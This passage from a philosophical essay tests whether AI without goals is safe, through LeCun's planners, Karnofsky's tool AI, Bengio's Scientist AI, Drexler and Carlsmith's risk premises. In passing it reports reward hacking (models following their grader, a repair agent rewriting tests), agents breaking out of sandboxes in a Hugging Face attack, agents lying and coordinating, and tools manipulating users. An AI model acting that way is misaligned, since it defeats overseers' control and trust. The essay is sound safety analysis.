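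This is the argument from instrumental subgoals, which Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave outside the scope of their paper. Elsewhere Boudry calls it weak and speculative, and in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) he objects that it "rests on contested assumptions" about how cognition and motivation fit together. He may be right that nobody has shown that advanced AI would seek power for this reason. But the claim in line 1 is that *only* natural selection produces such behaviour, so a defender has to show that the argument from subgoals is false, not just unproven. Friederich still worries about other catastrophic scenarios, though working on the paper left him less worried about evolution.

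In his best reply, Boudry distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which hold in every context and come with a deep impulse towards self-preservation, from the targets of digital systems, which are narrow, short-sighted and dependent on context. If AI only ever has narrow targets, its subgoals will be narrow too, and a system whose goal is to fix a bug by lunchtime has little use for military power. This is a good point, but it no longer depends on evolution, because whether targets stay narrow depends on what instructions people give and what training produces.

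The late versions of o3 that followed their grader suggest that training can also produce goals that are neither programmed nor the result of blind evolution. Boudry could treat that as careless breeding, where developers selected for what they measured and got something slightly different. He accepts that developers increasingly judge AI by its outward behaviour without understanding how it works inside, and points out that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years. But a puppy can't work out which behaviour would get it chosen for breeding, whereas GLM-5.3 occasionally considers how its answers will shape later models.

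### AI is not alive

Andreessen called AI "not alive" without explaining why life should matter. Ezequiel Di Paolo offers an explanation, and it supports a more careful argument.

1. Only a system that has to keep itself in existence can care about anything.
2. AI of the present kind doesn't have to, however capable it becomes.
3. Therefore, no future AI of this kind will care about anything.

Di Paolo is a leading contributor to the enactive approach, which holds that perception, reasoning and language grow out of the way living things maintain themselves. As Quanta Magazine explains, the approach goes back to the biologist Francisco Varela, who with Humberto Maturana coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-creation. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own parts and boundary. The simplest example is a living cell, whose metabolism builds the membrane that holds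 the metabolism together.

In 2005 Di Paolo noticed a tension in this idea. A cell has to let in matter and energy to build itself, but it also has to close itself off to remain a distinct thing. It survives by constantly adjusting what crosses its membrane, so conditions around it are good or bad *for the cell*. Di Paolo calls this existence precarious, because nothing guarantees that it will continue. A language model isn't precarious in this way, because its answers don't maintain the network that produces them and wrong ones don't damage it.

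Of the four premises, this one gives the strongest support for extending the claim to future systems, because line 2 isn't limited to a particular time. More data or faster chips wouldn't give a language model a metabolism. Someone would have to build a different kind of machine. Di Paolo imagines a robot whose skills fade if it doesn't use them, but which overheats when it uses them, so everything it does affects whether it can keep going.

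However, the conclusion is about caring, which belongs with felt desire. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they wanted an autonomous robot, since it might refuse to go to Mars and tell them to go instead. In his view, a machine that really cared would put its own existence ahead of its users' goals. A robot that cares about nothing would go to Mars and put the mission first, which makes it more like the system in the risk argument.

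An enactivist could reply that competence also depends on caring. If reasoning grows out of self-maintenance, a machine with nothing at stake might always fail in sufficiently unfamiliar surroundings, and then it couldn't steer towards power for long. This version of the premise would apply to the dangerous sense of "goal", but it is a prediction about what lifeless machines can do, and it could be wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no metabolism, and they still found routes that nobody had planned for them.

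### AI learns only to predict text

1. AI systems learn only to predict text.
2. Learning to predict text doesn't give a system goals.
3. Therefore, AI systems will have no goals.

Line 2 has some mathematics on its side. When developers train a base model, they adjust its parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the next word or fragment in a text somebody has already written, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that fragment. Each guess is scored immediately and cannot change what comes next in the text, so this kind of training doesn't directly reward the model for bringing anything about.

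Reinforcement learning does, because the model now writes the text itself and gets a score $R(x)$ for the whole attempt. In the simplest method, developers adjust the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[R(x)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $J$ is the average reward. The sum on the right is the same adjustment that would make the model better at predicting the text $x$. The difference is that $x$ is now the model's own attempt, and the reward determines how strongly the attempt counts. Every step of a successful attempt becomes more likely, including early steps that only paid off at the end. In their conversation, LeCun and Manyika discuss the same idea in games, where you have to play to the end before you know whether a move was good, and the training then passes the credit backwards.

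Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to repair a program and five pass the tests. If the model began those five by reading the error messages, and passed one of them by rewriting the tests, training makes both behaviors more common without anyone having to tell the model to do either.

Developers already train assistants and agents in this way, so line 1 is out of date. According to Fortune (2026), Bengio also says that developers train today's leading models to pursue objectives such as being helpful or engaging, and he warns that systems which optimise for outcomes can develop hidden objectives and learn to mislead.

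A defender could answer that rewarding a behaviour doesn't always create a goal. Reinforcement learning might leave a model with a huge collection of habits, like the if-then rules of Grace's house-tidying robot. This is possible, and the formula allows for it. But habits that repair one program may fail on the next, so training on varied tasks should favour models that can work out what would succeed in a new case. Finding out how far this has gone requires experiments on each generation of models, because results from one generation won't settle the question for the next.

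Even line 2 is doubtful by itself. Much of what people write is about pursuing goals, so a good predictor has to be able to continue a plan as a determined person would. Boudry attributes the apparent deceptions of language models to this ability to continue a story. He may be right about the cause, but once a model has tools, continuing a plan convincingly can include carrying it out.

### LeCun's machines with goals

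People often count LeCun among those who think AI has no goals, and his remarks about the drive to dominate make this easy to believe. In fact he wants to build AI that has them. His Harvard slides set out an "objective-driven" design in which a machine uses a world model, a learned simulation of its surroundings, to predict the results of its possible actions. It then chooses the actions that minimise two kinds of cost. In symbols, it looks for

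$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}}\left[T(s_N)+\sum_{t=1}^{N}G(s_t)\right],\qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$$

where $f$ is the world model, $s_t$ is the predicted state of the world at step $t$, and $a_t$ is an action. The task cost $T$ measures how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail cost $G$ applies at every step and penalises anything unsafe, and the machine can't change it. LeCun's example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. At the highest level, the planner reduces the distance to Paris, for which it needs to be at the airport. Reaching the airport then becomes the objective of the level below, which works out that it should go down to the street and take a taxi.

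These are instrumental subgoals, and the design produces them on purpose. The machine has goals with or without the guardrail, and its safety comes from the guardrail. Suppose somebody is about to cancel the trip, and the task cost is 10 if the machine lets them and 0 if it stops them (the numbers are invented). The machine will stop them unless the guardrail adds a cost of more than 10 for doing so.

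His later statements fit this picture. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that can plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective". That August he described guardrails such as subservience to humans, empathy, and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He regards these as the AI equivalent of animals' instincts and drives, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. In the 2026 conversation with Manyika he describes giving a machine a "desired target state" and letting it infer the steps. He also predicts that when AI systems are better than us at research, "we will still be their boss."

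LeCun's forecast is therefore about which goals AI will have. He told TIME in January 2024 that "We set their goals", and that nobody would build in a goal to dominate because doing so would be stupid and nobody would buy the result. This answers the risk argument only if machines end up with the goals we set and those goals lead to no harmful subgoals.

The objective-driven design is a serious attempt to secure both. An engineer who writes the objective down doesn't have to hope that training has instilled it, and LeCun recommends replacing most reinforcement learning with planning. But the guardrail can only penalise harm that the world model predicts. LeCun's list of unsolved problems includes planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain. He also lists learning the costs from observed behaviour, which could bring back the gap between the goal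 people intend and the goal the machine gets.

Most AI companies aren't building to this design, and LeCun doesn't think their agents are safe by nature. In April he said at Brown University (2026) that almost no agentic system can predict the outcome of its actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". When he discussed the attack on Hugging Face with Fortune's Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," and blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes that should have contained them. He didn't excuse the attack by saying that the agents had no goals.

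The word "exactly" is too strong, because the agents were instructed to use one specified weakness and went looking for others. The leaks are also awkward for his plan, since he proposes in his slides to solve the alignment problem through trial and error in sandboxed systems. He considers such incidents "totally preventable", which may be true, but then the reassurance depends on people preventing them.

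Eleven days later in Seoul, he called AI takeover science fiction. He argued that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly. These forecasts are about capability and speed, and would apply equally to AI with goals.

LeCun comes closest to switching between readings in his interview with TIME. He grants that people could build AI in millions of bad or dangerous ways, but says the question is "whether there is a way that it will go right". One safe design would answer that question, but a forecast about advanced AI has to cover the other designs too. For those, LeCun relies on a different premise, that "smarter, good AIs" will take down the bad ones.

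## Is "systems without goals are safe" true by definition?

The argument from "no goals" to safety also needs its second line, the safety conditional: if a system has no goals, it poses no takeover risk. Takeover risk by definition comes from systems that pursue goals, so a system that pursues none can't pose it. Read this way, the conditional is true, and we can know that without examining any AI system.

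For the same reason, we can't tell from the conditional whether a particular machine is safe. We would first have to find out whether the machine steers towards outcomes, which is the difficult part. Defining the conditional's terms so that we can check them in advance makes it more useful, but less certain.

### What "goal-less" and "safe" can mean

"Goal-less" can mean that a system's behaviour doesn't steer towards outcomes, or that the system meets a specification someone can check before using the system. The specification might rule out tools or reinforcement learning, or require a low score on some measurement. "Safe" can mean that the system won't seek power for its ends, or that it can't contribute to a catastrophe at all.

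| | Safe: will not seek power for its ends | Safe: cannot contribute to a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal-less: does not steer towards outcomes** | Close to a tautology | False; people can misuse the system, trust its errors or come to depend on it |
| **Goal-less: meets a specification of architecture, training or measurement** | Could be false, so each specification needs its own evidence | False for the same reasons, and also if the system seeks power despite the specification |

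The first combination is nearly a tautology, but not quite, because a system could end up with power it never sought. If a government found that a forecasting program gave better advice than its ministers, it might let the program make more and more decisions, even if the program wasn't steering towards anything.

An argument equivocates if its certainty depends on one combination of definitions and its conclusion on another. For example, a company might argue that its chatbot can't seek power because nothing without goals can. That premise is true by definition, but if the company has only shown that the chatbot has no internet access, the chatbot might still steer its users.

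### Survival of the fittest

Critics of evolutionary theory have made a similar complaint about "survival of the fittest", a phrase that Herbert Spencer coined and Charles Darwin adopted. If the fittest organisms are by definition the ones that survive, the phrase means only that survivors survive.

The usual reply is to define fitness without mentioning who survived. On trees blackened by soot, dark moths should be harder for birds to see than pale ones. A biologist can compare the wings with the bark, predict that more of the dark moths will survive, and count the survivors afterwards. The prediction could fail, for instance if the moths turned out to rest among the leaves, where the colour of the bark makes no difference. Fitness in this sense is a tendency, so two identical moths are equally fit even if lightning kills one of them.

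The claim that systems without goals are safe can have content in the same way. Its defender has to define "goal-less" without waiting to see whether a system seeks power, then argue that goal-less systems tend not to. The defender also has to keep to that definition. If a system that met it starts to seek power, and the defender replies that it must have had goals after all, the claim is again true by definition, like "survivors survive."

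Biologists can test their prediction by counting thousands of moths, and they lose little if it is wrong. Measuring how often a supposedly goal-less design leads to a takeover would mean letting takeovers happen, so the evidence has to come from weaker systems or from reasoning about the design.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a specification of this kind in 2012, when he criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds and displays a route and leaves the driving to the user.

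In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the short program that Karnofsky had sketched for a far more capable version. It goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores that outcome against the user's request, and keeps the best action so far. In symbols, it finds

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A}\;U\big(f(a,D)\big)$$

where $A$ is the set of possible actions, $D$ is a fixed body of data, $f$ predicts the outcome of an action, and $U$ is a score that the program builds from the request. The last line of the program reports $a^*$ to the user. Karnofsky's definition of an agent, which Stuart Armstrong quotes in *Tools versus agents*, has the same first step, but the agent then carries out the action. To tell a tool from an agent, we would only have to read the last line.

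According to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky also made a forecast in a conversation with the programmer Jaan Tallinn. He argued that people would inevitably develop AI along these lines, because most software naturally makes suggestions to humans. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate their memory, cars apply stability control, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Software that makes suggestions is easier to notice, but it is a small part of the total, and advice is often too slow or expensive to be worth having. Yudkowsky was right about this, and companies now sell AI agents as well as chatbots. However, his examples count only against the forecast, because a tool could be safe even if few people built one.

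### Why a report can be dangerous

Yudkowsky's separate objection to the safety of tools starts from the fact that no program can check every possible action. Even for the Rubik's Cube, he writes, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A program that plans better than people must therefore take shortcuts, and its plans will depend on those shortcuts as well as on the request.

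The user may also be unable to check the result. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the full justification is a search through billions of possible sequences. One could tell the program to prefer plans that users understand, but then it would have to take their reactions into account. In Yudkowsky's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near, and the patient dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

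Armstrong imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. An agent might decide to kill everyone. A tool would list that plan beside one that cures all diseases, and people would choose the cure. But a real plan would consist of steps like funding a laboratory or emailing a politician, so people would have to rely on the tool's summary to know what the steps would lead to. Armstrong concludes that the ability to summarise is "nearly the entirety of the problem". If the programmers define a good summary as one that people will later agree with, a plan that changes people's minds by force could score well.

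He does find one advantage of tools. A tool couldn't get far with a plan to kill people one by one, because its users would stop after the first few deaths. But he thinks a tool that has to work through people will select plans that they won't want to stop until it is too late. He judges tools to be slightly safer than agents, "but not by much".

This last argument depends on what the program scores. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader objected that a tool only reports which plans would score highly and doesn't try to bring about a high score. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) similarly distinguishes optimising advice for its results if the client follows it from optimising it for results overall. The second kind of optimisation favours manipulating the client's decision.

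Suppose $v$ is the value of a plan if the user follows it, and $q$ is the probability that the user follows it after reading the report. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | $v$ | $q$ | $q\times v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but dull | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Worse but exciting | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |

A program that maximises $v$ scores things the user might do, and it reports the dull plan. One that maximises $q\times v$ scores things the program might print. It reports the exciting plan, and would also choose the most persuasive wording if it could. Karnofsky's formula fits either program, depending on what is in $A$, and both end with the line "report". His specification is therefore easy to check but misses a difference that matters for safety.

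A tool that maximises $v$ has no reason to manipulate anyone, so Armstrong's argument about seductive plans doesn't apply to it. It can still misunderstand the request, and its users can still carry out a plan whose consequences they don't see. This problem is smaller if people can understand the tool's reasoning. Another of Armstrong's readers suspected that Karnofsky had imagined a more transparent and less powerful tool than the one Armstrong was attacking.

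A tool can also become part of an agent. Tallinn suggested to Karnofsky that a programmer could easily add a loop that keeps using the tool's predictions to maximise some goal, and Karnofsky thought this was probably right.

### Three conditions for dangerous agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give the conditional more content than Karnofsky did. They divide agency into three properties, each of which comes in degrees:

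- intelligence, the ability to acquire and use knowledge;
- affordances, the range of actions open to a system;
- goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome in the environment to another when everything else is equal.

They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the loss-of-control dangers they describe, and that removing any one would therefore mitigate "most categories" of that risk. Because it covers only "most" categories, this claim is weaker than the safety conditional, which allows no exceptions.

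Their definition of goal-directedness is broad. A chess program meets it because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns the probabilities in its data doesn't meet it, but would if its makers gave double weight to one class. So a cancer test that its makers tilt towards false alarms has a slight preference, though nobody expects it to seek power. This breadth doesn't weaken their case, because a system without even slight preferences also has no lasting objective.

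The system they propose, Scientist AI, would have high intelligence, no goals and very limited affordances. Limiting affordances provides a second line of defence in case goals emerge after all. One component would generate theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over the theories:

$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_{\theta}P(Y\mid X,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid D)$$

Here $X$ is a question, $Y$ is a possible answer, $D$ is the data, and $\theta$ is a theory. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and a proposed action has an 80 per cent chance of causing harm under one theory and no chance under the other. The system should report 40 per cent, whereas a system that relied only on the second theory would report zero.

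None of this shows that goals would stay out. A predictor trained on human writing might, for instance, reproduce the goals of the people it imitates. Scientist AI would therefore treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues also consider other ways in which agency could emerge, and propose a measure against each:

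| How agency could emerge | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| Training rewards the system for its effects on the world | Use a fixed objective and a fixed set of data, so that training changes only the system itself |
| Several answers are equally correct, so the system could pick one for its effects | Make sure each question has one correct probability, and exclude questions with contradictory assumptions |
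| A forecast changes the event it is about | Ask what would happen if the forecast had no influence |
| The system carries plans from one question to the next | Keep no memory between questions |
| A theory of the world contains a hidden agenda | Favour short theories; ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable before the data count |

Suppose that publishing an election forecast makes whichever candidate it names win. A forecast for either candidate would then be correct, so an accurate system could still choose the winner. Asking the system who would win if its forecast had no influence removes that choice. But the answer may be wrong about the real election once people read it, so the safer question can produce a less accurate forecast.

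Whether these measures work depends on the design, and they could fail. Bengio and colleagues don't expect Scientist AI to become an agent, but they call for more research on how agency might emerge in it.

### From a specification to a bound

Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the approach, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its researchers have since tried to prove a version of the conditional. The main requirement in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is consequence-invariance, which means that training must never select a predictor for what happens when people use its predictions. The predictor may learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as training doesn't reward it for causing them.

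They illustrate the requirement with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the published forecast of its next move. A consequence-invariant predictor treats the two directions symmetrically around zero, so it can't keep pushing the number towards 5 from both sides. They acknowledge that it could still push the number towards zero, because that target is symmetrical. They require only the training process to be consequence-invariant, since an imperfect predictor's uneven errors will usually break the symmetry.

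The requirement concerns how the predictor learns. Danger has a separate definition: a predictor is dangerous if using it, with a guardrail that withholds risky answers, raises the risk of a specified harm above a chosen threshold. This is the same move as defining a moth's fitness by its wings and its surroundings. The paper then connects the two with a bound:

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

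To find $R$, we would group untrained predictors by approximate training error and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If $C$ were a trillion, the bound would be 1 and therefore useless.

The inequality follows almost immediately from how the paper defines $C$ and $R$. But the claim that both numbers are small could be false, so the argument needs evidence for it.

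The case for a small $R$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot do severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be

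$$(10^{-2})^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$$

The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example's illustrative number depends almost entirely on it. If a single flaw kept a predictor from detecting one style of manipulation, the 10,000 errors could occur together, and the share could be as high as one in 100. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that $R$ is small in any specific scenario.

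They argue that $C$ should be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal towards dangerous predictors. But these predictors could still share some feature that training happens to favour. In practice, nobody can calculate $C$ or $R$ directly. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error would refute a claim that $R$ is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

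Other parts of the argument are also incomplete. The researchers describe what the step for separating facts from people's claims must achieve, but they don't give a finished algorithm for it. Many individually acceptable answers might together cause harm, so even with an ideal predictor, the researchers have to assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk low. The guarantee doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build around the predictor.

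That last exclusion matters because one intended use includes an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent proposing to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and the surrounding software compares the forecast with safety thresholds. The software then allows the patch, asks for a further check or a person's approval, or falls back on something safer. Even if the predictor has no goals, the agent does. The safety of the whole arrangement therefore depends on whether the predictor can recognise a harmful proposal from a capable agent, which is a harder requirement to meet than having no goals.

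### Safe designs in a world with agents

None of this work is a forecast that advanced AI will lack goals. According to the 2025 paper, people may build agents "in spite of the risks", for reasons that include profit and military competition. One purpose of Scientist AI is to act as a guardrail for such agents, which would be unnecessary if nobody built them.

The paper also describes how someone could turn Scientist AI itself into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding back the results. Tallinn raised this loop with Karnofsky. According to the paper, technical safeguards can't deal with it without laws and treaties.

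In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* attributed such behaviour to how companies currently train AI. He called this outcome "not inevitable" and said governance and a different training method could correct it. This is a claim about what people could do, so a reader who takes it as a prediction has moved from the design reading to the forecast reading.

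Drexler comes closer to a forecast. In his model, companies keep automating AI development and end up with a comprehensive set of AI services, including one that creates new services. One service might translate and another design spacecraft. Together they could do whatever a general-purpose agent could, without any single system having goals for the whole. Developers could test the parts separately and have independent systems check one another's work. Drexler therefore thinks there is surprisingly little practical reason to build a self-modifying general agent, which he calls an AGI agent.

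But someone may still build AGI even if the incentives are weak. Drexler writes that so many people want AGI that it will probably arrive "unless actively prevented", and that AI services would make it easier to build. Those services could include building dangerous agents. He also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and wants more research on whether interacting services could start to behave like an agent even if none of them is one.

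The agents now on sale are consistent with Drexler's model, which counts agents with limited tasks among the services. But they make the model less reassuring for someone who wants to say that AI has no goals. Even if the model is right, the future will contain many systems that steer towards outcomes, and probably AGI agents too unless people prevent them.

### Catastrophe without agency

A system without goals can also contribute to a catastrophe, because people can use it to pursue their own. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons or to write propaganda tailored to individual voters. Stuxnet, malware with no goals of its own, physically damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges because its makers had designed it to sabotage them.

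A system can contribute to harm without intending it. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The system had no goal of starting a war, but its warning might have contributed to one if he had believed it. An honest predictor can fail in the same way when its data don't contain enough information about a danger. Bengio and colleagues' definition of honesty allows for such mistakes, and their safety result doesn't cover them.

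Dependence can make a cautious system dangerous too. The guardrail in their design protects people by withholding risky answers, which works only if having no answer is safer. If a country's hospitals relied on a predictor to allocate scarce drugs and had lost the staff who used to do it, a day without answers could kill patients. Drexler also expects advanced AI to please people while harming them, as some games and news feeds already do, so users might grow more dependent on a service even as it made them worse off.

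One could defend the claim that systems without goals are safe by counting users as part of the system. A terrorist using a goal-less chemistry program has goals, so the two together are not a system without goals, and the claim doesn't apply to them. This reply deals with misuse but not with error. It also means a company can't call its product goal-less based only on how it built it, because whether the system has goals would depend on who is using it.

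## What the safety of goal-less systems adds to an estimate of risk

Suppose we grant the safety conditional in full, so that a system without goals never poses a takeover risk. To see how far this lowers the total risk from AI, let $A$ mean that somebody builds at least one highly capable goal-directed system before some date, and let $C$ mean that AI causes a catastrophe. Then

$$P(C)=P(A)\,P(C\mid A)+P(\text{not }A)\,P(C\mid\text{not }A)$$

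The claim that AI systems without goals are safe affects only the product on the right, which covers futures where nobody builds a system with goals. The claim rules out takeover in those futures, but leaves the risks of misuse, error and dependence, which can arise without an AI that has goals.

The numbers that follow are illustrations. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity, and the figures insiders call "p(doom)" are best guesses.

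An optimist and a pessimist can both accept the conditional, agree that $P(C\mid A)$ is 0.2, and ignore, for now, every danger except takeover. If the pessimist puts $P(A)$ at 0.9, the risk is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the optimist puts it at 0.05, the risk is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The pessimist's estimate is 18 times the optimist's only because they disagree about $P(A)$, which is a disagreement about the forecast reading.

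Suppose that AI without goals has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in some other way, such as misuse. The pessimist's total rises only from 0.18 to 0.182. The optimist's total rises from 0.01 to 0.029, and about two-thirds of it now comes from cases where AI has no goals. Someone who is confident that AI will have no goals should therefore worry more about misuse than about takeover.

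Accepting that goal-less systems are safe changes a risk estimate only for people who used to think such systems might take over. If the optimist and the pessimist had both put that chance at 4 per cent, dropping it to zero would lower the optimist's estimate by 3.8 percentage points and the pessimist's by only 0.4. The estimate therefore falls least for the people who are most worried about agents. And if goal-less systems are safe by definition, the 4 per cent was always a mistake.

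### "Most" and "all"

A single exception makes the forecast reading false. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5 per cent chance of building an agent, and that they decide independently. The probability that at least one does so is

$$P(A)=1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

On average, 19 of the 20 build something without goals, so "most AI will have no goals" is an excellent forecast. But "no AI will have goals" is probably false. For $P(A)$ to be only 5 per cent, each developer's chance of building a system with goals would have to be about 1 in 390.

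*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives reasons to expect exceptions. Once some developers can build powerful agents, others will become able to build them too, and they will differ in how cautious they are, how much they care about profit and how far they trust their own systems. Carlsmith is discussing whether developers will release unsafe agents, but the same differences affect whether they build agents at all. He adds that many industries have similar pressures without a race to the bottom on safety. For instance, drug companies compete to be first, but regulation and legal liability still hold them to a standard.

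### When developers' choices are linked

Real developers don't decide independently. They read the same research, copy one another's products and obey some of the same laws. In the table below, each developer still has a 5 per cent chance of building an agent, and only the correlation between their decisions changes.

| How the 20 decisions are linked | Chance of at least one agent |
|---|---|
| Either all of them build agents or none does | 5% |
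| There is an even chance of a treaty that stops everyone; without it, each has an independent 10% chance | 44% |
| No link | 64% |
| Exactly one developer always builds what the others won't | 100% |

A restraint that would hold back every developer, such as an enforced treaty, would make the forecast more plausible, so its defenders should name one. Rivalry makes the forecast less plausible because, in the last row, each company that stays out leaves a gap in the market for another. Shared causes can also raise every developer's chance of building a system with goals, as demand for agents seems to be doing now.

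A defender could also say that one agent among 20 systems wouldn't be enough for a catastrophe. This is a reason to lower $P(C\mid A)$, and it makes "most AI will have no goals" somewhat useful for estimating risk even when "no AI will" is false. Suppose each agent has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If all 20 developers build agents, the risk is about 33 per cent. If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of building one, the risk is about 2 per cent, although somebody will probably build one.

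However, a great many copies of one developer's agent can be running at once. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, ran on a single research model. Copies of a system may also coordinate better than groups of people do, according to Carlsmith, and damage from many uncoordinated systems could add up to a catastrophe that none of them caused alone. But he also thinks people might contain even quite harmful failures, and then respond with recalls, new laws or bans. People have already held back from cloning humans, for example.

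### Goal-less systems as guards

Goal-less systems could lower $P(C\mid A)$ by guarding against agents, which is one purpose of Scientist AI. Carlsmith expects powerful agents to arrive in a world full of non-agentic systems, which "may help manage risk" from the agents. If $P(A)$ is 0.9 and good guards cut $P(C\mid A)$ from 0.2 to 0.1, the total falls from 0.18 to 0.09. Halving the chance that anyone builds an agent would reduce it by the same amount. Goal-less designs can therefore help reduce risk even if the forecast reading is false.

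The safety conditional is useful here because a guard with goals of its own might side with the agent it was watching. But the guard also has to recognise harmful plans, and the developers who build dangerous agents have to use it. If the developers responsible for half the danger refuse, $P(C\mid A)$ falls only to 0.15. Some probably would refuse if guards were expensive or made their products worse, since Carlsmith points out that such drawbacks put careful developers at a disadvantage.

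Guards could also have side effects. An economy that runs on automated systems, even goal-less ones, gives a power-seeking agent more systems it could take over. And if people trusted the guards, they might build agents they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose $P(A)$ rose from 0.5 to 0.9 as a result, while the guards halved $P(C\mid A)$. The total would fall only from 0.10 to 0.09.

### Carlsmith's six premises

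Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. His argument is about what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy;
- agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world;
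- strategic awareness, which means that the model is good enough to show what gaining power over people would achieve.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans ahead but doesn't qualify, because its model of the world includes only the game.

In 2023 Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reported how likely a group of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, thought the same premises were. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

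| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Reading of "AI has no goals" that could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% | Forecast, if the reason is that such systems are too hard to build |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | Forecast, if the reason is that people won't need them; design, if goal-less systems can do the same work |
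| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive | 40% | 58% | Design, if goal-less systems help to make agents safe |
| 4. Some APS systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Design, through guards |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | Design, through guards |
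| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | None |
| All six | About 5% | 1% | |

Premises 1 and 2 together correspond to $P(A)$, which is 0.52 on Carlsmith's estimates, and the other four correspond to $P(C\mid A)$, which is about 0.10. The match is rough because someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith also leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so his total omits much of the risk that remains if nobody builds an agent. He called his numbers unstable because low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from 1 to 40 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

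The forecast reading accounts for most of the 20 per cent chance he gave to premise 2 being false, in which case collections of specialised systems might do the work without together forming an APS system. One reason he took this possibility seriously was the descriptive reading, that the AI of 2021 lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. He thought this might be a clue to which kinds of system would matter economically, but he treated it only as evidence about the future. That evidence is weaker now that companies sell agents.

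If we change only premise 2 in Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, setting it to 5 per cent, the total risk falls to 0.3 per cent. If we set it to 100 per cent, the total rises only to 6.4 per cent. So a confident forecast of "no goals" would nearly eliminate the estimated risk, but a confident forecast that AI will have goals would add little, because most of Carlsmith's doubts were about later premises.

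The superforecasters show that someone can expect agents and still think the risk is low. Their figures for premises 1 and 2 multiply to 0.72, well above Carlsmith's 0.52, yet their overall estimate of 1 per cent is a fifth of his. They made that estimate separately, and multiplying their six figures gives only 0.2 per cent. They doubt that agents would do enormous damage and that people would fail to stop them. Carlsmith moved only "somewhat" towards their view. He found few of their written arguments persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

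### Breakdowns with other premises

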